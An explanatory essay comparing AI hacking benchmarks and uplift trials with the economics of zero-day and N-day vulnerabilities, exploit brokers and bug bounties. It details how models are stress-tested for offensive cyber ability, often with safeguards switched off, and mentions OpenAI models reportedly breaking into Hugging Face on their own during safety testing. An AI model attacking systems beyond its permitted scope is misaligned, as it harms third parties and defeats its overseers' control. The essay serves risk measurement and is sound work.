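# Do tests of AI hacking ability match the real economics of software vulnerabilities?

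## Background: software flaws, who pays for them, and how AI models are tested

AI developers and governments test AI models for hacking ability. They give a model exercises (puzzles, real flaws to turn into working attacks, simulated company networks to break into) and count how many it completes. Officials and companies then treat the score as a guide to how much the model would help an attacker. It is an open question whether the score is a good guide, but data from outside the laboratory can help answer it. Companies and governments pay for software flaws, sometimes millions of dollars, and security firms record how soon attackers use them. Interpreting these data requires knowing what the buyers are paying for.

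### The life of a flaw

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that could let someone make it do something its maker meant to prevent. For example, a program for opening documents, used on millions of office computers, might have a mistake in the code that reads incoming files. A file with the right contents could then trigger the forbidden behavior. Such a mistake may go unnoticed for years.

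Then a researcher finds the flaw. The maker has no fix and probably doesn't know the flaw exists, so it is a zero-day. The name refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw, according to RAND's 2017 study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*.

A researcher who has found a flaw cannot do much with it without an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to gain some effect, such as running commands on someone else's computer. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study that draws on about thirty expert interviews, lists what the exploit's author has to establish. The author must find out whether the flaw allows anything useful, whether the exploit works reliably, whether it might alert the victim, and whether it works on more than one version of the program. For a widely used product, this may take six to eighteen months of full-time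 work. Longer testing makes the exploit more reliable, but it also gives the software's maker more time to find and fix the flaw.

Even a good exploit may not be enough to take over a computer on its own. In the example, a rigged document might give the attacker control of the document program and nothing else on the machine. To take over the computer, the attacker would need further exploits, each getting past another layer of defence. Exploits combined this way form an exploit chain, and each exploit in it is called an exploit primitive. DeSombre Bernsen reports that attackers now often need a chain to achieve any effect on modern business systems.

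*Using Incentives to Shape the Zero-Day Market*, a policy brief by Segal from about 2016, lists what a researcher can do with a flaw: use it, publish it, report or sell it to the software's maker, or sell it to someone else, such as a broker, defence contractor, government agency or criminal group. Holding on to the flaw is risky because another researcher may find it independently, which the trade calls rediscovery or a collision. DeSombre Bernsen finds that collisions are increasingly common, since a few large companies make most of the software that researchers study. Collisions also damage trust between buyers and sellers. When a flaw sold as exclusive turns up elsewhere, the buyer has only the seller's word that it was a collision and not a second sale.

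When the maker learns of the flaw, it writes a fix, called a patch, and the flaw usually gets an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The flaw is then called an N-day. It is publicly known but still present on every computer whose owner has not installed the patch, and attackers can use the announcement and the patch to develop an attack. The time between the flaw becoming public and the first observed attack is called the time to exploit. Once there is evidence of real attacks, the flaw may also be added to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps the best-known list.

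This last stage gets less attention than zero-days, but it matters more to most victims. Segal points out that most attacks use known flaws that someone has failed to patch.

### Four things for sale

Bugs have no single price. Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd (Open Source Security, 2026), thinks most of the confusion about the market comes from talking as though they did. *What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) separates four things that buyers pay for. Many of the essay's figures are second-hand, and Ellis made his career in one part of the trade, but the four categories are useful.

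| What money buys | What it is | Typical buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | The flaw itself, in code or hardware | Software makers, through bug bounties |
| Exploit primitive | A tested way to get one useful effect from a flaw | Brokers, and firms that assemble chains |
| Chain | Several primitives that together take over a target | Governments |
| Access | The target's data, messages or logged-in session | Intelligence services, surveillance companies, criminals |

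A phone's maker and a broker may both pay for flaws in the same phone, but they are buying different things. The maker pays a bounty for information it can use to patch the flaw, which makes the flaw useless. The broker pays for a tool that will keep working, which requires that nobody else learn of the flaw. The ratio of the two prices therefore has no clear meaning.

A government that buys a chain often pays for upkeep too, because any software update can break part of it. Ellis estimates that for the best-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of first use. A broker's price for a finished chain therefore differs from the price of a government contract to keep it running, even when the code is identical.

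Access is different again because the buyer doesn't care how the seller got in, so a stolen password will do. According to a March 2025 US indictment that Ellis cites, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email account it broke into. That price reflects the cheapest way in, which may not involve a software flaw.

The four overlap more than the table suggests. Ellis's own example of a price for a defect is Apple's top bounty of $2 million, but Apple offers that amount for a full chain. Apple's offer still differs from a broker's because Apple then fixes the flaws.

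A broker's list price can mislead because it is the most the broker publicly says it will pay, and actual sales are mostly secret. Ellis calls a published price sheet "a bounding curve, not a transaction record".

### Who buys, and on what terms

Segal, following earlier work by RAND, sorts buyers by what they want a flaw for and by whether its maker ever finds out.

Software makers want to hear about flaws in their products at once, so they offer bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws. They generally ask only for a basic demonstration that the problem is real. Platforms such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne run bounty programmes for other companies. A few outside buyers also pass flaws on to software makers. According to ForkLog, the Zero Day Initiative buys flaws from researchers, gives the details to companies such as Microsoft or Google and sets a deadline for the fix.

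Brokers and the governments they supply want secrecy, exclusivity and exploits that work every time. Brokers do not tell the software's maker about the flaw. Many researchers can reach a government buyer only through a broker, because selling directly requires an existing contract or the right acquaintance, according to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees. An exploit can pass through several middlemen, so the buyer may not know who wrote it, and the author may not know how many governments have it.

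Governments also differ in which exploits they will accept. DeSombre Bernsen says US agencies insist on very high accuracy, trust and stealth, which pushes them towards the most expensive exploits. Chinese agencies buy through many separate contracts and keep using exploits after they become N-days. Government demand accounts for many of the exploits used in attacks. About half of the zero-days that Google found in real attacks in 2023 and 2024 traced back to commercial vendors with government customers, though that count leaves out undetected attacks.

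Criminals want a return on their money, so they use a cheaper method if it works. Some buy flaws and never report them to the maker, but Ellis argues that ransomware gangs (who lock up a victim's files and demand payment) mainly buy access and do not care whether it came from a zero-day, an N-day or a stolen password. The highest broker prices are therefore a much better guide to governments breaking into well-defended phones than to the attackers a hospital or a small company is likely to meet.

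### How AI models are tested, and what the results decide

The oldest kind of test comes from human contests. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), players solve hacking puzzles to recover a hidden string of text, the flag, from each one. Anthropic, which develops Claude, entered it in seven security competitions during 2025, several of them CTFs, partly to compare it with students and professionals in the same event.

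An exploit benchmark is a fixed set of tasks in which a model must reproduce or exploit real vulnerabilities, which is closer to the work that brokers pay for. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a Chinese model by British and American government institutes, used one called ExploitBench, in which the model is given a vulnerability and must produce a complete exploit. Some testers go further and don't use prepared tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes the firm's suite in which models work on real software and hardware.

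In a cyber range, the model has to complete a series of linked steps in a simulated network, as an intruder would. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has acknowledged that its ranges lacked features of well-defended real networks, such as active human defenders and a penalty for setting off alarms. It has since built harder ranges, the newest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no route planted by its designers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what the public could get from them.

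Developers and governments give overlapping reasons for this work. Anthropic had recently banned a user with little coding ability who was using Claude to develop malware, and it wanted to know where such abilities were heading. AISI says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

In the United States, a model's score on cyber tests can now affect who gets access to it first. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, requires security agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners receive the model, and may work with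 officials to choose partners that would help protect critical infrastructure. The scheme is voluntary, and the order authorises no licensing requirement. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials had completed the framework by its deadline.

British officials have used test results mainly to warn people. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. The agency's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), extends the warning to every organisation. Acting on the warning costs money, so it matters whether officials have interpreted the score correctly.

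### Checking a score against the outside world

Calibration means checking an instrument against something outside itself. A thermometer can have evenly spaced marks and still be wrong, and studying the marks won't reveal the error. To find it, one has to put the thermometer in something whose temperature is known, such as melting ice, and see whether it reads 0°C.

The outside reference also needs care. Water boils at 100°C at sea level but at about 95°C at an altitude of 1,500 metres, so someone who uses boiling water to check a thermometer on a mountain, and forgets about the air pressure, will reject an accurate thermometer.

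Hacking scores need an outside check because the discovery of software flaws and their exploitation do not always rise together. In early November 2026, British officials pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software makers were finding and fixing, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A test of how well models discover unknown flaws would have been a poor guide to those attacks.

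Three outside measures are available: the prices brokers advertise, the amounts bounty programmes pay, and the time to exploit. For each, one can ask whether it should change when models' scores rise, and what else could change it.

Broker prices should reflect, among other things, how hard an exploit is to produce. If models make the work easier, more sellers can offer the same exploit and its price should fall. Better defences should raise prices by making exploits harder to build. Ellis, citing a 2019 conference talk by the researcher Mark Dowd, counts roughly five components in a full takeover of an iPhone in 2015 and roughly ten by 2019. Whether AI raises or lowers prices is also disputed. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, published by AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, argues that a flaw's value comes entirely from how few people know of it. On that view, flaws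 that any user of a public model can find become nearly worthless, and flaws that models miss become worth more. List prices could then rise while models' test scores also rise.

Bounty payments indicate what a flaw is worth to the company that has to fix it. More capable models should lead to more reports, and the Internet Governance Project (2026) expects cheap discovery to act as a supply shock to any scheme that pays per flaw. A company might respond by cutting its rates, or by keeping them and spending more in total, so the average payment and the yearly total could move in opposite directions. Companies can also change their rates and budgets for reasons unrelated to how hard flaws are to find.

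Of the three measures, time to exploit is the closest to actual harm. It should shrink if models help attackers turn newly announced flaws into working exploits. But it would also shrink if defenders got better at noticing attacks, or if more attackers already had the exploit before the announcement. Some studies measure from the patch and others from the disclosure, so two studies can report different times for the same attacks.

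## What capture-the-flag and exploit benchmarks measure

In every test of hacking ability, the tester does part of the attacker's work, such as picking the target, pointing to the flaw, switching off a defence or supplying the tools. The score covers only the work left to the model. Tests with similar names can therefore measure quite different skills, depending on what the model receives and what it has to produce.

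### What a model has to do to score

Puzzles are the simplest kind of test. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 of them from four capture-the-flag contests. In one, a website's published code contains a username and password, and a mistake in the login check lets a player get past the one-time code. The model receives the files and a connection to the site, and it scores if it returns the flag. *Cybench* grades difficulty by the time the first human team needed to solve each puzzle in its original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. An ordinary team would need longer, since only the fastest team counts and the largest contest had 4,493 teams. The times were a good guide to which puzzles models found hard. The eight models tested in 2024 succeeded on most attempts at puzzles with a time of 11 minutes or less, and without hints they solved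 none with a longer time. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the set.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses real software, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 projects. In the standard setting, the model receives the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, and it must write a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the flaw. The input must crash the unpatched program but not the patched one, which confirms that it triggers the right flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach the bug, not that they could do harm with it.

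Anthropic's Firefox test measures whether a model can turn a crash it is given into a working exploit. Each model got five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 (the part of the browser that runs code from web pages), for 250 attempts in all. To succeed fully, the model had to write an exploit that read a secret and copied it to another folder, which JavaScript alone cannot do.

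Two harder tests of exploit writing appeared in spring 2026, and Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran the company's models on both. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. A program checks each attempt for 16 abilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running the attacker's own code in the engine's process, so a model can earn partial credit. ExploitGym, from UC Berkeley and three other institutions, covered 898 patched flaws in open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gave no partial credit. The model must run its own code on a remote machine, fetch a flag from it and convince an AI judge that it used the assigned flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the assigned flaw. The older Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, of which 15 were through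 the assigned flaw.

All of these tests cover a single program or machine, while cyber ranges test attacks across a network. The Last Ones, one of the UK AI Security Institute's earlier ranges, is a 32-step break-in at a simulated company, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Its network was small and weakly defended. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the newest range, Zero Energy, went through threat modelling and a security design review. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* takes its scenarios from real incidents and adds monitoring tools that react to the intruder and simulated employees the model can try to deceive.

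Irregular's *FrontierCyber* gives the model a real phone, router, database or browser and a fixed goal, such as reading the phone's messages, with no planted flaw and no hint about where to look. A hidden value becomes visible only when the model reaches the goal. Some tasks use an old version with a known flaw, and Irregular marks these separately. Because nobody knows the solution to the other tasks in advance, Irregular has to predict their difficulty from factors such as the strength of the defences and the likely length of the exploit chain. It sorts tasks into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite.

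### How tests disagree about the same models

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 on several of these tests in spring 2026, and the improvement varied widely from test to test.

Mythos Preview solved all 35 Cybench puzzles that Anthropic ran, on every attempt, according to kenhuangus, a newsletter that reviewed the company's published results. Anthropic called the test "no longer sufficiently informative". On CyberGym, the score rose from about 0.67 to 0.83. On the Firefox test, the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview* gives 2 working exploits for Opus 4.6 and 181 for Mythos Preview, an increase of about ninetyfold. These are successful attempts out of 250, not separate flaws.

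The CyberGym and Firefox results are compatible because an exploit takes many steps and one failure can ruin it. Suppose an exploit needs ten steps, and one model gets through each step 60% of the time and another 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the first model completes the whole exploit about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰) and the second about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). In this invented example, a moderate gain on a single step becomes a hundredfold gain on the whole exploit, so scores on short tasks can give little warning of a jump in exploit ability. Only a month before it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

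Benchmarks also become less informative when models score at or near the maximum, which testers call saturation. A model that solves every puzzle may have barely managed it or found the whole set trivial, and differences between strong models disappear. The research group Epoch AI thinks this confused people who compared Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Many of the first benchmarks used in the comparison were close to saturation, so the two models looked similar, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. On the UK institute's expert-level tasks, which were not saturated, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, at 71.4% against 68.6%. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the top tier for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model reached it for any flaw on the standard set-up.

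Pass rates also hide how close a failing model came, because a failure on an all-or-nothing test looks the same whether the model was one step short or nowhere close. AISI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, never solved Zero Energy. Anyone following only the pass rate would have had no warning that GPT-6 Astra would solve it.

### Scores in late 2026

In May, Mythos Preview still could not solve half of ExploitBench. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI also retired both its own capture-the-flag test and the separate CVE-Bench because its models had saturated them.

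ExploitGym leaves more room for higher scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks in May, or about 17%, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Mythos Preview had two hours for each task, while OpenAI limited how much text GPT-6 Astra could write and set no time limit. OpenAI also used a later version of the test, with 869 tasks.

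Comparing two models under the same conditions is more informative. The table compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests run by OpenAI, Irregular and AISI.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how a program operates without its source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit flaws, nearly all of them zero-days, in software like that inside OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
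| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Reach a goal on a real system | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry a multi-stage attack through to the end | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, exploitation (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in short tasks | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, evasion (Irregular) | Avoid detection in short tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | Take over a simulated company network | Never solved | Solved in every completed run |

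Depending on the row, GPT-6 Astra is ten times as good as its predecessor or no better at all.

On FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy tasks, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. If the bands tracked difficulty well, success rates should fall from each band to the next, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose slightly from Easy to Hard, and GPT-6 Astra's was higher on Hard tasks than on Medium ones. Irregular accepts that a single difficulty prediction can be wrong and judges capability by the whole suite, though the split between Medium and Hard seems to provide little information about difficulty. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite tasks, but the sample is small. A model able to solve a fifth of such tasks would still fail all seven about one time in five.

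### From a high score to a real attack

Treating a high score as evidence of real offensive ability involves an argument with at least four premises:

1. The tasks resemble real targets.
2. The model has not already seen the answers.
3. Finding the target's weakness, which the tester often does for the model, is not the hard part.
4. Nobody is defending the target, or the defenders would not stop the attack.

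Many exploit tests lack realism because they leave out defences. Anthropic ran its Firefox test without the browser's process sandbox, which confines a misbehaving page, so a success there is only one link in the exploit chain needed to take over the browser. The basic version of ExploitGym runs with optional defences off. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says testers are "very far away from measuring" whether a model can do something dangerous in a real environment.

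Benchmark builders have mainly responded by putting defences back. ExploitBench keeps V8's internal sandbox, and only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress inside it. OpenAI went further and had GPT-6 Astra attack a widely used browser, with source code, web access and up to 64 helper agents but no advice from its experts. After 29 hours, the model had an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then found that the tested build lacked some of the defences in the official release. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. In this one case, the missing defences had made the task easier, but the model also succeeded against the version that included them.

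Irregular was more cautious about the same model, having seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One browser exploit it reports ran the model's code inside the affected process, but with the content sandbox switched off. Completely taking over an ordinary browser would require another exploit to escape that sandbox. OpenAI nevertheless placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by developing working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The findings may not conflict, because OpenAI's browser test allowed web access while Irregular's tests did not, and the two may define "hardened" differently. Outsiders cannot determine whether they conflict because OpenAI has withheld the names of its targets.

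Models may have seen a benchmark's answers during training, a problem usually called contamination. Cybench checked for this in 2024 and found that nearly all the puzzles the models solved were newer than their training data, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The check doesn't rule out contamination in later scores, because the contest organisers had published detailed solutions that could be in the training data of a 2026 model.

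A model can get full marks on an ExploitBench task without exploiting the flaw being tested. In May, Mythos Preview wrote an unusually reliable exploit for one flaw, using a plan that Lee had discussed with another researcher and dismissed as too complex. In September, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the same flaw but took over the engine anyway, using a different flaw it recalled from 2024. OpenAI gives this as an example of why Astra's 100% score may be inflated. It rebuilt the test with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026, after the model's training data ends, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* puts the model's score on that version at 39.0%.

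Memory may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit. The scoring may also differ, since the 100% is based on the best of five attempts at each flaw, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of running the attacker's code. GPT-6 Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the rebuilt test and used them in its exploit chains, which it cannot have done from memory.

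Irregular tries to avoid contamination by keeping the CyScenarioBench scenarios private and by using current systems in FrontierCyber. But current systems change, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public or patched by September. Irregular therefore compares models only when it runs them on the same version of the test at the same time, which makes it hard to track progress over a year.

Some attackers rely on flaws that are already public (N-days), and a model that recalls published exploits and adapts them could help these attackers. Contamination, where a model remembers a test's exploits from its training data, therefore weakens a score mainly as evidence about zero-days. The score may still be fairly good evidence about N-days.

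Testers also give models information about the flaw. ExploitBench supplies a description of the flaw and the patch that fixes it, and ExploitGym supplies an input that triggers the flaw. This is fairly realistic for N-days, because an attacker working from a newly released patch has some of the same material. It is not realistic for zero-days, because the attacker must first find a flaw, and finding and exploiting do not improve together. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained well behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. *From Controlled to the Wild* similarly criticises tests with a predefined goal for missing the open-ended exploration that real targets require.

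Irregular agrees that giving the model the flaw makes a test narrower, but does not think counting the flaws a model discovers would solve the problem. The faulty code may never run in the target's configuration, or the attacker's input may never reach it. FrontierCyber requires the model to find a way in and then use it, which is a good reason to give its results more weight than ExploitBench's.

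Defenders are the hardest thing to simulate. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching Zero Energy and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. An alert team might notice an intruder in that time, but the test cannot show whether it would. GPT-6 Astra became much better at breaking in, but its evasion score in the table barely changed, which suggests that detection still matters. However, its success rate more than doubled on CyScenarioBench, where monitoring tools respond to the attacker. Irregular concedes that no simulation fully reproduces the defences and human behaviour of a working company.

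In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on their own during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This accident is the closest thing to a trial against a real organisation. One break-in is not enough to estimate a success rate, but it shows that models can succeed against real targets.

All four premises concern scores that are too high, but scores can also be too low. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound because better prompts, longer runs or further training might bring out more ability. Slater says that his company's agents passed every public benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts. Axios reports that some testers now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release, and that larger cyber tests are becoming too expensive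 to build. A low score from a rushed test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Turning scores into estimates of risk

Even a perfectly realistic test would give only the percentage of tasks solved, not a number of attacks or a sum of money. Two published methods try to link that percentage to these quantities.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa, Flynn and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack and divided them into stages. They then looked for bottlenecks, stages that are costly for attackers and that AI might make cheaper, and wrote 50 test tasks covering different stages.

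How much a model helps an attacker depends on which stage of the attack it speeds up. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 5 to write the exploit and 60 to avoid detection. A model that makes exploit writing ten times as fast would save 4.5 hours, while one that halves the time spent avoiding detection would save 30. In this example, the flat evasion score in Irregular's results would matter more than the perfect exploitation score. For a different attacker, such as a government team breaking into a phone, exploit development might take most of the time, and the exploitation score would then matter more.

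The method's weakness is that it relies on past costs, and attackers choose their techniques partly by price. If exploits became very cheap, some criminals who now buy stolen passwords might switch to exploits, and a stage that hardly featured in their attacks before would become central.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, goes as far as estimating harm. Barrett, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, each for a particular kind of attack. Each model combines estimates of how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage a success does. In simplified form:

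expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, the expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers to 150 and the chance of success to 3%, the expected harm rises to $22.5 million. Increasing both inputs by half more than doubles the total. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way, so the researchers use ranges instead of single values and run many simulated combinations to see how widely the results vary.

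The researchers asked specialists how a model with a given score on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real bug bounties compiled by Zhang, Ji and colleagues, would change each quantity in the estimate. They also used language models to simulate more experts. Because the assumptions are visible, a critic can dispute one number without rejecting the whole estimate. But Cybench is now saturated. Once a model solves every puzzle, a more capable successor gets the same score, so that part of the estimate doesn't change. How scores translate into success is also still a matter of opinion, though trials of people working with and without a model could begin to replace that opinion with measurements.

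## Uplift: how much AI adds to what an attacker can do

Researchers can measure how much a model helps an attacker by giving the same task to people with and without it. The difference between the two groups is the model's uplift:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

Both rates have to describe the same kind of person. If 10% of novices can break into a test network unaided and 30% can do it with a chatbot, the uplift for novices on that network is 20 percentage points. Some studies instead report the ratio of the two rates, which here is 3. Ratios can mislead when few people succeed, since a rise from 1% to 3% gives the same ratio.

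A benchmark score measures what the model achieves alone, so it can be a poor measure of uplift. For example, a model that solves 60% of a set of tasks may add almost nothing for an expert who already solves 95% of them, while one that fails every task might still help a novice past the one step that was stopping them.

Uplift also differs from total harm. A trial usually measures only the change in the chance of success, which is just one of the quantities in SaferAI's formula for yearly harm. A small uplift for a busy ransomware gang could do more damage than a large uplift for people who don't want to attack anyone.

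The harder part of the definition is "without AI". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which sets its limit for hacking at "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)". Those tools now include other AI models. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with a search engine, 40% with an existing free model and 45% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 35 points over the search engine, which shows how far AI has changed hacking, and 5 points over the free model, which shows what releasing the new one would add.

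Researchers have not settled on what to compare AI access against. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that some give the control group only basic internet search, while others allow other software or human experts. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because the word doesn't specify what a study is estimating. The word also implies that AI helps, which not every trial has found.

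### RAND's trial of novices and technical users

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift among less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Only half had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and determination, so a large difference between them probably comes from the AI.

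Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps in a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the two harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects on chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

The harder chains therefore provide little evidence about uplift, because they were too difficult to separate the two groups, just as a saturated benchmark is too easy to do so.

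The 18 points are also very uncertain, because there were not many novices. Suppose half of the 157 participants were novices, with 39 in each group, and suppose 20% finished without AI and 38% with it. That would be about 8 people against 15. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 39 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 39) ≈ 0.10

and the 95% confidence interval is about two standard errors either way, or roughly −2 to 38 points. If four of the 15 had run out of time, the estimated uplift would have dropped to about 8 points. Even in the impossible case where all 157 were novices, the interval would still run from about 4 to 32.

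So the trial is compatible with AI having no effect on novices and with AI tripling their success rate. It is even weaker evidence that novices gain more than technical users. Novices gained 18 points and technical users gained 5, but the margin of error on that 13-point difference would be about 30 points with groups of this size. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly call the evidence limited.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A criminal who expects to be paid may already be motivated, and so might gain less than a volunteer. But if AI stops beginners from giving up, it could increase the number of people who become attackers, which a success rate would not measure.

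Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant either, and the comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish slowly instead of failing, their times would make the AI group look slower.

Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured uplift from products with their safeguards on. The Zero Energy tests, run with safeguards off, came closer to measuring what an attacker could do with a model that never refused.

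### The same challenges with an AI agent

RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, and four weeks later it published a re-test that made the trial look out of date. In the re-test, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's program that lets a model run commands and write software by itself. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful hacking knowledge.

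| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Leading models of August 2025 and earlier | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Tool | Chatbot | Agent that runs commands itself |
| Who carried out the attack | The participant, with advice | The model, with a person dealing with stalled processes |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | All solved |

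Both results can be right because the two studies tested different setups. A novice using a chatbot has to describe the problem, understand the answer, type in the commands and notice when something has gone wrong, and can fail at any of these steps even if the advice is good. An agent reads the error message itself and tries again. RAND also used newer models in the re-test, so it cannot show how much the model and the tool each contributed. Running the older models as agents, or the newer ones as chatbots, would have helped to separate the two effects.

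The re-test had no human participants, so it did not measure uplift directly, but the trial allows a rough comparison. Almost nobody in it completed the harder challenges unaided. If novices could get the same results from Claude Code as RAND's researchers did, their uplift on those challenges would be close to 100 percentage points. Sperisen and colleagues think anyone who can install the program could do this. That is plausible given how simple the prompts were, but it is untested, and they acknowledge that some people would find installing and running the program daunting.

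When a person hands the whole task to an agent, their success rate with AI is the agent's success rate. If they couldn't do any of the tasks alone, their uplift equals the benchmark score, provided they have the same model and tools as the tester and the model doesn't refuse. The more work agents do without help, the better a benchmark score should predict uplift for novices on the tasks in the test.

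Opus 4.6, one of the two models that solved RAND's challenges, almost never produced a working exploit on Anthropic's Firefox test. A model can therefore help beginners carry out RAND's attacks and still be poor at writing the exploits that brokers pay for. Sperisen and colleagues' conclusion is about unpatched systems, where an attacker can use flaws that are already public. RAND's earlier participants could not manage even some of those attacks, so the uplift is real, but it is at the cheaper end of the market.

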